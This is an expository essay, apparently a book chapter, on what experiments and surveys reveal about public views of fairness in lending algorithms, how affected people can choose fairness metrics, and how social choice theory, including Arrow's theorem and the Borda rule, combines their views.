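The way people share money does not reveal what they think is fair, because most people also want money for themselves. Someone who keeps 70% may think that 70% is fair, or may think that 50% is fair and be a little greedy. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, published by Cappelen, Hole and colleagues in 2007, reported an experiment that dealt with this problem. The researchers gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school a credit of 300 kroner each, then about 50 dollars. A random draw determined whether each student's investments would double or quadruple. The students chose how much to invest in each of two games, and in each game they proposed how to divide the income that they and another player had produced. The researchers paid each student according to one randomly chosen proposal, either the student's own or the other player's.

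The students chose their investments, but luck determined their rates of return. Three ideals of fairness therefore lead to different divisions of the income. Strict egalitarians split it equally. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible only for their choices, so a player who made two thirds of the investment gets two thirds of the income. Libertarians let each player keep what their own investment produced, including any part due to luck. In these examples, the last three columns give the fair amount for player 1 in kroner.

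| Player 1 invests | Player 2 invests | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, quadrupled | 200, quadrupled | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 200, quadrupled | 100, quadrupled | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| 200, quadrupled | 200, doubled | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| 100, quadrupled | 200, doubled | 400 | 267 | 400 |

To allow for greed, Cappelen and colleagues assumed that a student who keeps an amount y of the total X gets a satisfaction of

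V = γy − β(y − m)² / 2X

where m is the amount the student considers fair, and γ and β are the weights the student puts on income and on fairness. Satisfaction is highest at y = m + (γ/β)X, which is the fair amount plus a mark-up for self-interest. The mark-up is the same fraction of the total in every pairing, while m depends on who invested what and on the student's ideal. The way proposals vary between pairings is therefore evidence about ideals, even when everyone keeps too much.

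The average offer to the other player was 27.1% of the total, and 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals would require. The researchers could not tell which ideal each student held, but they estimated that 43.5% of the group were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. These estimates assume that everybody holds one of the three ideals, but they still show considerable disagreement among students of similar age and education who all knew the same facts.

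A much larger experiment, reported in *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), avoided the problem of greed by asking more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to divide other people's money. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, two workers did a job for the researchers, and one received six dollars while the other received nothing. Each participant could leave the money as it was or share it between the workers. Some participants learned that the winner had been lucky, and others that the winner had performed better. A third group learned that the winner had been lucky but that sharing the money would reduce the total.

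When people could redistribute pay between workers, those who equalised it even when one worker had performed better were classed as egalitarians. Those who left the winner with more even after a lottery were classed as libertarians. The rest were meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports that 37% of people worldwide are meritocrats, 37% are libertarians and 27% are egalitarians. In Canada, 70% were meritocrats, while in China 71% were libertarians.

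Each participant saw only one version, so these shares also describe populations rather than individuals. The share of meritocrats is the share of people who accepted inequality based on performance minus the share who accepted it after a lottery. The label "libertarian" covers everyone who left a lottery result alone, including some who may only have been reluctant to interfere with strangers' pay. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that people in different countries may also understand "luck" differently, and that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning.

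National stereotypes about fairness can mislead. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier comparison in which the United States and Norway had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. A lender that defended its model as a reward for merit would have persuaded the meritocrats, a similar share of each public, but more people in Norway would have rejected merit as a justification.

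Across the 60 countries, the source of an inequality affected people's choices much more than the cost of reducing it did. This weakens the position of a lender whose main defence is that equal acceptance rates would cut its profit from 450 units to 300. The comparison is only approximate, however, because the cost in the experiment came out of two workers' pay rather than a company's profit.

### Dividing a loan

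People may apply different principles to loans than to rewards for work. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. In their first experiment, 200 people each saw one pair of applicants and rated the fairness of three decisions: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting the money equally, and splitting it in proportion to the two rates.

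| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Compared with an equal split | Compared with all to the better applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | No clear difference | Proportional fairer |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Proportional fairer | Proportional fairer |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Proportional fairer | No clear difference |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Proportional fairer | No clear difference |

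The proportional split did best overall. Saxena and colleagues call it "calibrated fairness", but the idea is much closer to Aristotle's proportional equality and is unrelated to the metric called calibration. Similarly, the economist James Konow found in 2000 that students in Los Angeles divided other people's earnings roughly in proportion to each person's performance, according to the 2022 review by Almås and colleagues.

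Real lenders do not divide loans like this. An applicant with a 10% chance of repaying would get $5,000 under the proportional split. On the invented lender's terms, with 25% interest, that loan has an expected loss of $4,375, and the borrower would probably default. The participants may have been thinking about how to share a fund between two people who both wanted it, rather than whether the debt would help either of them. Their answers are evidence that many people dislike winner-takes-all decisions between similar applicants, but poor evidence that people want banks to lend to those who are very unlikely to repay.

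An employer cannot divide a job proportionally among applicants, and Saxena and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to indivisible goods. In the closest parallel from these experiments, the worker who performed better got all six dollars, and many people accepted that outcome. But both workers had already done the job when they were compared, whereas a hiring model predicts performance. Someone who accepts higher pay for better work could therefore, without contradiction, object when a model ranks an applicant second for a job that neither candidate has done.

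### Different beliefs about the facts

Two people can hold the same principle of fairness and still disagree about a lender's cutoff because they hold different beliefs about why some borrowers don't repay. Suppose both think that differences in effort can justify unequal access to credit but differences in luck cannot. One believes that group B repays less often than group A because more people in B are careless with money. The other believes that more people in B were laid off and had no savings. Folkestad (2026), in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*, reports that Cappelen and Tungodden regard this kind of disagreement about causes as an important part of political disputes over redistribution, in which people who share the ideal of merit draw opposite conclusions from it.

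Beliefs about the causes of inequality matter most to meritocrats. A consistent strict egalitarian would object to the gap in loans whatever its cause, and a consistent libertarian would accept it. According to Almås and colleagues' 2025 paper, people around the world believe, on average, that luck contributes more to inequality than merit does. If so, many meritocrats must think much of the inequality around them is unfair.

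Some causes mix luck and choice. A person without family savings may choose to skip a bill, but only because they need the money for rent. Andre (2021) found that people do not correct their judgements of merit for the unequal circumstances that shape choices, because they are uncertain what would have happened in equal circumstances. Roemer's method deals with this uncertainty by assuming that people at the same rank within their type have made the same effort. If Andre's finding carries over to credit, many people would not make that assumption, and would judge a borrower who paid 18 of 24 bills by that number rather than by the borrower's rank within their type.

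People also disagree about whether a model works. In 2019 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that runs behavioural experiments, tested how much this matters and reported the results in *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information*. Participants acting as bank executives chose between two strategies. Bank A judged loan applications on financial information such as salary, employment and debts, and choosing it earned the executive £5. Bank B used advanced computing techniques and a broader range of personal information, and choosing it earned £6.50. The researchers then showed each of 1,828 other people in the UK, the spectators, a pair of executives who had chosen different banks, and let them move money between the two. One in five of these decisions, chosen at random, determined what the executives were actually paid.

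Some spectators read only this description of Bank B. Others also read a warning that its data might be linked to gender, ethnicity or social media use, so it might offer different people different amounts of credit. Spectators who read no warning moved an average of 28p from the Bank B executive to the Bank A executive, while those warned about gender moved 62p. Spectators who thought Bank B's techniques were more accurate took about 13p less from its executive for each point on an eleven-point scale. But they rated accuracy after moving the money, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

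The researchers also asked everyone to assume that Bank B was more accurate and say whether they would change their decision. Among spectators who had read no warning, the average transfer to the Bank A executive fell from 28p to slightly below zero. Among those who had read the warning about gender, it fell only from 62p to 44p. The difference between the two groups therefore grew from 34p to 48p, whereas it should have disappeared if spectators objected to Bank B only because they doubted its accuracy. The second decision was hypothetical, and some people may not have believed what they were asked to assume, but many spectators seem to have had an objection that more accurate predictions would not resolve.

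### Which information a lender may use

The warnings were designed to measure objections to proxies, which are information linked to a protected feature without naming it. Moving 75p from the Bank B executive to the other would have left them with equal pay. The share of spectators who moved more than that, leaving the Bank B executive worse off, was 17.5% without a warning and 33% with one. But 22% of those who read a warning rewarded the Bank B executive by moving money to them instead.

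It is less clear whether the spectators objected to the proxies or to the unequal results. Each warning mentioned both the data and the result, for example that Bank B "may end up offering different levels of credit to men and women". A spectator who does not mind proxies but wants men and women to get equal credit would have reacted the same way as one who minds the proxies themselves. The warning about gender also gave salary as an example of a proxy, although Bank A used salary too. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that many people dislike the combination of proxies and unequal results, but a lender cannot learn from it which of the two to change.

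The warning about social media had about as much effect as the warnings about gender and ethnicity, although heavy users of social media are not a historically disadvantaged group. Some people evidently object to a lender using certain data for reasons unrelated to discrimination. They may think that their posts are private or have nothing to do with repaying a debt.

American opinion is similar. For its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), Consumer Reports asked 4,073 adults in September and October 2025 which kinds of data they would be comfortable with AI using for decisions such as loan approvals. Employment history was chosen by 36%, location by 22% and education by 25%. Only 10% chose social media activity, and the same share chose medical history. The most common answer, at 40%, was "none of the above". The list did not include income, existing debts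 or a record of repaying earlier loans, so people who gave that answer may still want lenders to consider such evidence.

People may want a decision maker to know about a protected feature for one purpose and not for another. Saxena and colleagues ran their loan experiment two more times, each with 1,800 new participants. One version gave the race of two male applicants, one Black and one white, and the other gave the gender of two white applicants. Under all three definitions of fairness in the study, race and gender are irrelevant once the repayment rates are known, but participants did not treat them as irrelevant.

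When the white applicant had the higher rate, people rated the proportional split as fairer than giving him everything, regardless of the gap between the two rates. When the Black applicant had the higher rate and the gap was large, people no longer rated the proportional split as fairer. At rates of 90% and 10%, people also rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split, but only if he was Black. The results for women were similar to those for Black applicants, and the results for men were similar to those for white applicants.

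Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for affirmative action. The evidence fits a modest version of that idea, in which people are more willing to reward a strong applicant from a disadvantaged group. It does not show that people support a lower standard for disadvantaged applicants, because no option gave more money to the applicant with the lower repayment rate, and participants still preferred the proportional split to an equal one except when the rates were almost the same. Some participants may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Part of the evidence is that a difference was statistically significant for one race but not the other, which is weaker than a direct test of whether the difference varied by race.

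### Whether position changes judgement

The Behavioural Insights Team's report gives only weak evidence that the people most at risk of discrimination feel most strongly that proxies are unfair. Its summary makes this claim but adds that it is not conclusive, and the detailed results are weaker still. Women who read the warning about gender moved somewhat more money than men, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.165). White and non-white spectators reacted almost identically to the warning about ethnicity. However, only 13% of the sample was non-white, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than £1 between the two groups, so the results leave open whether ethnicity affects these judgements.

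Consumer Reports found clearer differences in what people want from financial companies. Among Black respondents, 32% named reduced bias in decisions as one of their top three priorities, compared with 20% to 22% of white, Hispanic and English-speaking Asian respondents. Democrats were more likely than Republicans (39% to 23%) to be very concerned that AI in financial services could treat groups unfairly. But the survey found no notable demographic differences in how comfortable people would be with AI in particular situations, such as approving mortgages. Members of a disadvantaged group may give fairness higher priority without judging a given system differently.

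Having money at stake affects what people do. In the Norwegian experiment, most students kept more than any of the three ideals allowed. Stakes can also affect beliefs. Almås and colleagues conclude in their 2022 review that the evidence is consistent with a self-serving bias in people's beliefs about the sources of inequality. Loan applicants have a motive to think the model is inaccurate if they were refused, and to think it correctly rated them as reliable if they were approved.

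Whether position changes people's principles is harder to establish. The same review reports that richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country. But Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) found that American MBA students, many of whom will go on to well-paid jobs, are less likely than the general public to be strict meritocrats. Neither comparison can show whether money changed people's views or whether people with certain views were more likely to become rich or study business.

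The experiments with spectators are weak evidence of how refused applicants feel, because spectators had nothing to gain or lose. Consumer Reports asked people who had been through an automated credit decision how they felt about it, and 37% felt generally positive while 34% felt generally negative. Only 20% of respondents would be at least somewhat comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages. Experience might make people more favourable, but the difference could also arise because some of the people with experience got the credit, and because the decisions they experienced may have mattered much less to them than a mortgage.

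### Wording, explanations and machines

How people judge a lender also depends on how the question is asked, so a campaigner and a bank could truthfully quote different figures from the same survey. In the Consumer Reports survey, 75% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to unfair or biased treatment. But when asked what effect AI would have, only 26% expected more discrimination, while 18% expected less, 16% expected no effect and 39% were unsure. When people chose up to three of AI's biggest risks from a list, only 16% included increased bias, while errors and job losses each got more than 40%.

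People's judgments of fairness can depend on what they have just read. The Behavioural Insights Team also asked its spectators about a hypothetical Bank B that paid no British corporation tax. Those who had read no warning about data would have moved 155p to the other executive, compared with 108p among those who had just read the warning about social media. The researchers suggest that people who have just heard about one dubious practice may become more forgiving of the next.

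The evidence is mixed on whether explaining a decision changes how fair people think it is, though lenders and regulators often hope an explanation will help applicants judge whether a refusal was fair. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, cites one study in which the scenario affected people's sense of justice more than the style of explanation did. It also cites a small experiment, with 160 participants, in which the type of explanation affected how fair a decision seemed.

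Their own experiment, with 8,860 British adults, tested whether an explanation helps people spot a wrong decision. Each participant saw five credit decisions, three of which were mistaken refusals, and could accept or challenge each one. Some participants saw only a list of the data available to the algorithm, with the average values for past applicants. Others, with or without that list, learned which factors the algorithm had used and how much they mattered, and one group saw the exact rule it had followed.

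The people who saw only the data did best, with 82% of their judgements correct, compared with 75% for those who saw the exact rule. Yet those who saw the rule were more often confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76%, compared with 72%). The explanations did the most harm when the rule itself was bad, and made little difference when the algorithm had used false data about the applicant. In one case where the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000, 51% of the people who saw only the data challenged the refusal, compared with about 31% of those who saw the rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule was good.

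Some of these mistakes could be disagreements about fairness. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Another mistaken refusal involved an applicant who earned £180,000 a year but had recently had a debt passed to collectors. A participant who thinks a high income should not excuse unpaid debts might accept that refusal on principle, and the researchers would count this as an error.

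People may also judge a decision differently because a machine made it. Consumer Reports asked Americans what explanation they would want for a refused loan if AI had made the decision, and if people had. The answers were nearly the same, and the most popular choice in both cases was a list of all the factors and their importance (63% for AI and 61% for people). But 77% thought that consumers should be able to opt out of AI in major financial decisions, and 38% wanted more legal protection when AI was involved than when it was not, which suggests that many trust machines less than people.

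The British experiment with the two banks is harder to interpret on this point. The Behavioural Insights Team concludes that people have a negative view of algorithms in lending, because 17.5% of the spectators who had read no warning moved more money than was needed to equalise the executives' pay. But these spectators may have been objecting instead to Bank B using more personal information than Bank A, and 28.5% of those who had read no warning moved money towards the executive who had chosen Bank B.

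### Proportional shares or equal rates

Studies of public opinion can appear to contradict each other. Saxena and colleagues found support for splitting loans in proportion to repayment rates, while *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) found that demographic parity came closest to people's idea of fairness. Demographic parity ignores repayment rates, so it seems the public cannot want both.

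The two studies measured different judgments. Saxena and colleagues asked participants to rate ways of dividing money between two individuals. Srivastava and colleagues showed participants the predictions that pairs of algorithms made for several people, along with those people's race and gender, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Someone can believe both that a more reliable applicant should get more and that an algorithm looks suspicious if it favours one race. The first belief is about what individuals are due, while the second may be about evidence of discrimination, close to Hellman's view that unequal error ratios are a sign of possible unfairness.

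The studies also differed in their options and stakes. The loan experiments did not offer demographic parity as a choice, and most of the choices they did offer would make no sense for a prediction about a single person. Srivastava and colleagues asked about predictions of crime and skin cancer. A false prediction of crime can lead to someone losing their freedom, whereas an applicant who gets less of a loan may be able to borrow the rest elsewhere.

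The two preferences may also lead to similar results in practice. If the invented lender replaced its cutoff with a lottery weighted by each applicant's chance of repaying, the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates would rise from 0.5 to 0.81. A person who favours proportion for individuals and a person who favours equal rates for groups could both prefer the lottery to the cutoff, though they might change their minds on learning that it would turn the lender's profit into a loss.

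### From opinion to fairness

A survey can show what people think is fair, but they may be wrong. Saxena and colleagues say they have not shown their participants' views to be desirable, and they do not think the choice of definition should rest on opinion polls alone. Most people in a society can accept an unjust practice, as many once accepted that banks would not lend to a married woman without her husband's signature.

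Disagreement alone does not establish pluralism, the position that several conceptions of fairness are reasonable and none has been shown to be better than the rest, because people also disagree about questions that have one right answer. Disagreement is better evidence for pluralism if it persists among people who know the relevant facts, have nothing to gain and have considered the objections to their view. The 60-country experiment partly met the first two conditions, because participants knew why one worker had all the money and could not profit from their decision. They still divided into three large camps, but nobody challenged them to defend their choices, and some might have changed their minds if challenged.

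Opinion is more useful for testing claims about people. If a bank says its customers consider its use of data fair, a survey could refute that. Philosophers also make such claims when they argue that a theory is mistaken because almost everyone would reject its conclusions, and an experiment can check whether most people do reject them.

Experiments can also identify judgements that deserve less weight. People who punish tax avoidance less because they have just read about social media data are responding to something irrelevant to tax. The effect of race in the loan experiments should not be dismissed in the same way, because a history of discrimination could be a good reason to treat two applicants with the same repayment rate differently. Deciding which influences are distortions and which are reasons requires a moral argument, which the experiments do not provide. Even if a majority of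 the public approved of the invented lender's single cutoff, the lender would still have to justify it to the 370 people in B it refused who would have repaid.

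## Asking those affected and combining their answers

A lender that owes a justification to the people it refuses could begin by asking them what they would accept. General opinion surveys are little help, because most respondents will never apply to that lender and the questions are seldom about its model. Asking the people affected is difficult, because the lender has to find out what each of them thinks and then combine their different views into one policy.

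### Four ways to ask

Researchers can show people two models, ask which is fairer, and infer from the answer which metric they prefer. Suppose a participant compares the invented lender's single cutoff with the policy of 600 loans in each group, and picks the second. She may want equal acceptance rates, but she may instead like the 300 extra loans, or the rise from 42% to 75% in the share of B's would-be repayers who get one. To separate these motives, a researcher would need more comparisons, such as the single cutoff against 300 loans in each group. Only someone who values equal rates for their own sake has much reason to prefer 300 loans in each group.

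In relabelling, people look through a list of individual applicants and change any decision they think is unfair. Someone who turns a refusal into an acceptance may think the model misjudged the applicant's finances, or may believe the prediction but think the applicant should have the loan anyway. An engineer who treats every change as a factual correction will build some moral judgements into the model without knowing which they are. People who review applicants one at a time also don't see acceptance rates for different groups, so the method can miss concerns about how groups are treated.

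A more direct approach is to explain the metrics and ask people to pick one. This demands more of participants, and some may misunderstand the metric they choose. It also limits them to the metrics listed. They could write their own criterion instead, but few people can put one in a form a computer can check. Someone has to help them translate it, and may make it more precise than they intended.

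### Eighteen people, eight metrics

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people with no background in AI to choose fairness metrics for a credit-rating model. The simple model was trained on German records of 1,000 people, with 20 features each, and correctly rated 76% of the 200 people in the test set. Each participant spent an hour with an interactive display that explained eight metrics, then ranked their top three and set a limit on how much unfairness they would tolerate.

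Six of the metrics compare groups, such as women and men, or subgroups, such as young women and older men. They include demographic parity, equal opportunity and conditional statistical parity, which here treats job, savings, employment and credit history as legitimate features. The other two concern individuals. Consistency measures whether a person gets the same rating as the five most similar people in the data. Counterfactual fairness, as the display calculated it, measures whether a rating stays the same when only the entry for gender, age or foreign-worker status changes. This is weaker than Kusner and colleagues' test, which also changes anything that gender has affected.

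| Metric | People who ranked it first | People who ranked it in their top three | Points (3 for first, 2 for second, 1 for third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 15 | 36 |
| Consistency | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Two people ranked consistency and counterfactual fairness joint first and appear under both in the table. Supporters of conditional statistical parity said that features such as job and savings predict repayment, so people should be compared with others who share them. One participant objected that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing people with equal histories could hide unfairness to young people.

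On average, participants would tolerate a gap of 9.28 percentage points between groups, and their limits ranged from 0 to 30. If they applied those limits to acceptance rates, only one of the 18 would tolerate the invented lender's 30-point gap, and four would tolerate the 12-point gap under its four-fifths policy.

Luo and colleagues describe the limits as stricter than the law generally expects. Whether they are depends on the lender's acceptance rate, because the American four-fifths rule of thumb limits the ratio between two groups' acceptance rates, while these limits apply to the difference. If a lender accepts 60% of the group with the higher acceptance rate, the four-fifths rule allows a gap of 12 percentage points, so the participants' average limit of 9.28 points is stricter. If it accepts 30%, the rule allows only 6 points, so the participants' average is looser.

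### Three negotiations

The researchers then formed three teams of six, spreading people with similar preferences across them, and gave each team an hour to agree unanimously on a metric.

Team 1 mostly decided by majority vote. It chose subgroups over broad groups, dropped the three least popular metrics, and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After more discussion, it adopted conditional statistical parity for the model as a whole and counterfactual fairness as a second check when somebody complains.

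Everyone in Team 2 explained their top three, and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed, because the team would accept only a unanimous result. One member then suggested applying conditional statistical parity first and an individual metric afterwards. Five of the six wanted that metric to be counterfactual fairness, the sixth wanted consistency as well, and the team included both.

One member of Team 3 was absent, and two people dominated the team's debate. The side that favoured counterfactual fairness won, so the team ranked that metric first and conditional statistical parity second.

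Strangers with different views agreed within an hour, which is encouraging. But they did so largely by adding metrics together, which let everyone keep their preferred metric. No lender took part, and the teams did not have to decide how much profit or accuracy to give up.

### Could a model keep these agreements?

A model that is not given gender, age or foreign-worker status passes the study's version of counterfactual fairness. If it decides on savings alone, it also satisfies conditional statistical parity for savings, because everyone with the same savings gets the same rating. It may still fail that test for jobs, since women and men in the same job can have different savings. The lender could close the resulting gap in ratings by lowering the savings threshold for women in that job, but then changing an applicant's gender could change their rating. Agreements that sound similar can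 therefore require different models. Teams 1 and 2 put conditional statistical parity first, so they would have reason to lower the threshold, while Team 3 would have reason to leave the gap.

Team 2 also demanded consistency, which a lender with a sharp cutoff can meet only approximately.

Checking compliance may be even harder. Gender, age and foreign-worker status, with two values each, make eight subgroups. If the legitimate feature has four categories, the 200 people in the test set fall into 32 cells, about six in each. Changing one person's rating in a cell of six moves its acceptance rate by about 17 percentage points, more than the 13-point difference between subgroups that participants would tolerate on average.

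The agreements also settle less than they seem to. If the legitimate feature is the chance of repaying, the invented lender's single cutoff satisfies both conditional statistical parity and this version of counterfactual fairness. An advocate for group B who came to oppose that cutoff could therefore sign Team 1's agreement without realizing that it permits the cutoff.

### Choosing features and writing criteria

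In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) let 30 people make more of the decisions usually left to experts. Using the same German data, participants chose which features the model should treat fairly, ranked them, picked or invented a metric for each, and set a limit. Sessions lasted nearly two hours.

Four of the 30 participants thought fairness meant judging people on their ability to afford the loan. The metrics on offer did not fit that view, so the researchers based their analysis and published totals on the other 26. That was reasonable for a study of metrics, but it excluded the people whose views were closest to the lender's claim of merit.

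The 26 participants chose six features each on average. Gender and foreign-worker status were chosen most often, by 21 people each, followed by age, chosen by 20. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, which has no special legal protection, and 25 of the 26 combined protected features with unprotected ones. Ten changed their priorities after working through the metrics, so a single survey beforehand would have missed those changes.

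Together, the participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. Counterfactual fairness appeared in 31 pairs, metrics that participants devised themselves in 28, and equal opportunity in 20. Twenty participants used different metrics for different features. The limits participants set were often strict, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness on age, for example, but the limits for their own metrics ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

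Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to build their own fairness criteria. Participants first described fairness in their own words. They then saw cards explaining existing metrics and turned their ideas into testable rules with help from software and a researcher. They produced 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Number | People who wrote one |
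|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| A new metric for outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model may use features | 18 | 12 |

The largest category, rules about which features to use and how much influence each should have, was not on the list in *EARN Fairness*. Some participants wanted to remove gender or telephone ownership from the data. One wanted credit history to have the most influence, and gender and age to have none. Two thirds of participants wrote at least one such rule, though the software's tools for writing them may have encouraged this. A lender that asked only about metrics would have missed these concerns.

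One participant combined counterfactual fairness with demographic parity for gender, and required a model to pass both. For the invented lender, with groups A and B in place of women and men, this would be ruinous. Suppose it ignores the group and accepts a share x of applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, y of those at 70% and z of those at 40%. Its acceptance rates are

A: 0.6x + 0.3y + 0.1z

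B: 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4z

These are equal only when x = z, so the lender would have to accept its riskiest applicants as often as its safest. Its expected profit, 450x − 300y − 1,000z, would then be negative unless it made no loans.

A tolerance of 9.28 points helps a little, letting the lender make at most about 139 units by accepting a random 31% of its safest applicants and nobody else. It would lend to 19% of A and 9% of B. The gap in points is smaller than before, but B's rate is still half of A's. The participant surely did not intend this and would probably have revised the criterion after seeing the result.

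### What small samples can show

These studies are good evidence that people without technical training can do this work and that some of them hold views that standard metrics miss, but poor evidence of how common any view is. Seven of 18 people (39%) put conditional statistical parity first, but even with a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 64%.

The researchers recruited participants through public and university channels, so the samples were not random. The 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* had an average age of 28. Only two were British, although the study took place at a British university, so many may have had personal reasons to care about how a model treats foreign workers. The three studies also share a research team, a dataset and most of their metrics, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be.

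### When the middle wins

*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) lists social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences, among the traditions of involving people in the design of AI. One of the theory's best-known results concerns options that lie along a single line.

Four of the invented lender's policies can be ordered from profit towards parity by the number of loans they make in B. All four make 600 loans in A. In B, the single cutoff makes 300, the four-fifths ratio 480, equal opportunity 539 and parity 600. Suppose a manager prefers 300 loans in B, a debt adviser 480 and an advocate for B 600, and each likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Preferences like these are called single-peaked.

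The adviser's choice then beats every other policy by two votes to one. The adviser and the advocate vote for 480 loans over 300, and the adviser and the manager vote for 480 over 539 or 600. The reasoning works for any odd number of voters. If someone proposes a policy to one side of the median voter's favourite, the median voter and everyone on the other side will oppose it, and together they are a majority. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948.

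The median is also hard to manipulate. If the manager pretends to want no loans in B, the median stays at 480, while the average falls from 460 to 360. A lender that plans to act on the tolerances people give should therefore use the median. In *EARN Fairness*, the median for the group limits was 9 points, close to the average.

But the median voter's choice isn't necessarily fair. If two more managers join the meeting, the median falls to 300, even though nobody has changed their mind or offered a new argument. Majority voting also ignores how much is at stake for each person.

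### How a second question can produce a cycle

Now suppose that people also care whether the lender ignores group membership. Three policies are on the table:

- *One cutoff at 80%* ignores the group, earns 450 units, and has an acceptance ratio of 0.5.
- *Parity* makes 600 loans in each group and earns 300 units, but accepts people with a 70% chance of repaying only in B.
- *One cutoff at 70%* ignores the group, accepts 90% of A and 60% of B, and earns 150 units.

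The manager ranks them by profit, and the advocate ranks them by how nearly equal the acceptance rates are. The third voter, an applicant from A with a 70% chance of repaying, most wants a loan. If he can't get one, he wants the lender to treat people with his score alike.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Cutoff at 80% | Parity | Cutoff at 70% |
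| Advocate for B | Parity | Cutoff at 70% | Cutoff at 80% |
| Applicant from A | Cutoff at 70% | Cutoff at 80% | Parity |

A majority prefers the 80% cutoff to parity (the manager and the applicant), parity to the 70% cutoff (the manager and the advocate), and the 70% cutoff to the 80% cutoff (the advocate and the applicant). The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

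Whoever sets the agenda can then choose the winner, because in this example the policy that enters last always wins. If the meeting votes on the two cutoffs first, the 70% cutoff wins that vote and then loses to parity. If it votes on the 80% cutoff and parity first, the 80% cutoff wins and then loses to the 70% cutoff.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better voting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. Suppose at least two people rank three or more options, and a rule turns their rankings into a group ranking that contains no cycles. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

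- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Despite the theorem, majority rule works well when preferences have a single peak, because the rankings that cause cycles do not arise. Cycles may also be absent when preferences are more complicated. *EARN Fairness* reports rankings from 18 people who had no shared favourite metric. If we assume that each person prefers any metric in their top three to any outside it, conditional statistical parity is still the clear winner under majority rule. It beats every other metric in a head-to-head vote, including counterfactual fairness by 11 to 6 and consistency by 12 to 6.

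Arrow's theorem also does not cover methods that use more information than rankings. When an application is refused, the applicant may lose a home while the manager loses a small part of a bonus. If a lender can compare losses like these, it can weigh them, though people may dispute the comparison. The theorem is separate from the proofs that fairness metrics conflict, which would apply even if a lender's stakeholders agreed about everything.

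### Models that vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a system that models people's views and casts votes on their behalf. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, an organisation in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops to charities. Its staff sometimes had to place more than 100 donations a day and often chose what was convenient, so 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer, but volunteers might have to drive further.

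The project began with 23 participants drawn from the staff, charities, volunteers and donors. Each compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and the time since they last received a donation. Software used these choices to build a model of how much weight the participant gave each feature. Participants could also build a model by setting the weights directly, then choose whichever model represented them better.

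When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, so b wins with three points, against two for a and one for c. If c drops out, a and b tie. The Borda rule avoids cycles by giving up Arrow's third condition, since the group's ranking of a and b can depend on c.

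In tests on past donations, the combined algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants also trusted it and considered it fair. Only 15 of the 23 participants completed every individual session, including five volunteers and two donors. Anyone building such a system therefore has to decide whether to give each person or each kind of stakeholder an equal say.

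A lender could use the method to rank applicants, but not to decide how many to accept. Asking people to judge pairs of applicants would also reveal little about whether people want equal acceptance rates. Luo and colleagues later explored collective choice for credit, but their teams negotiated instead of having models vote. The researchers planned to use the Borda rule if a negotiation failed, but did not need it.

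### Choosing before you know your place

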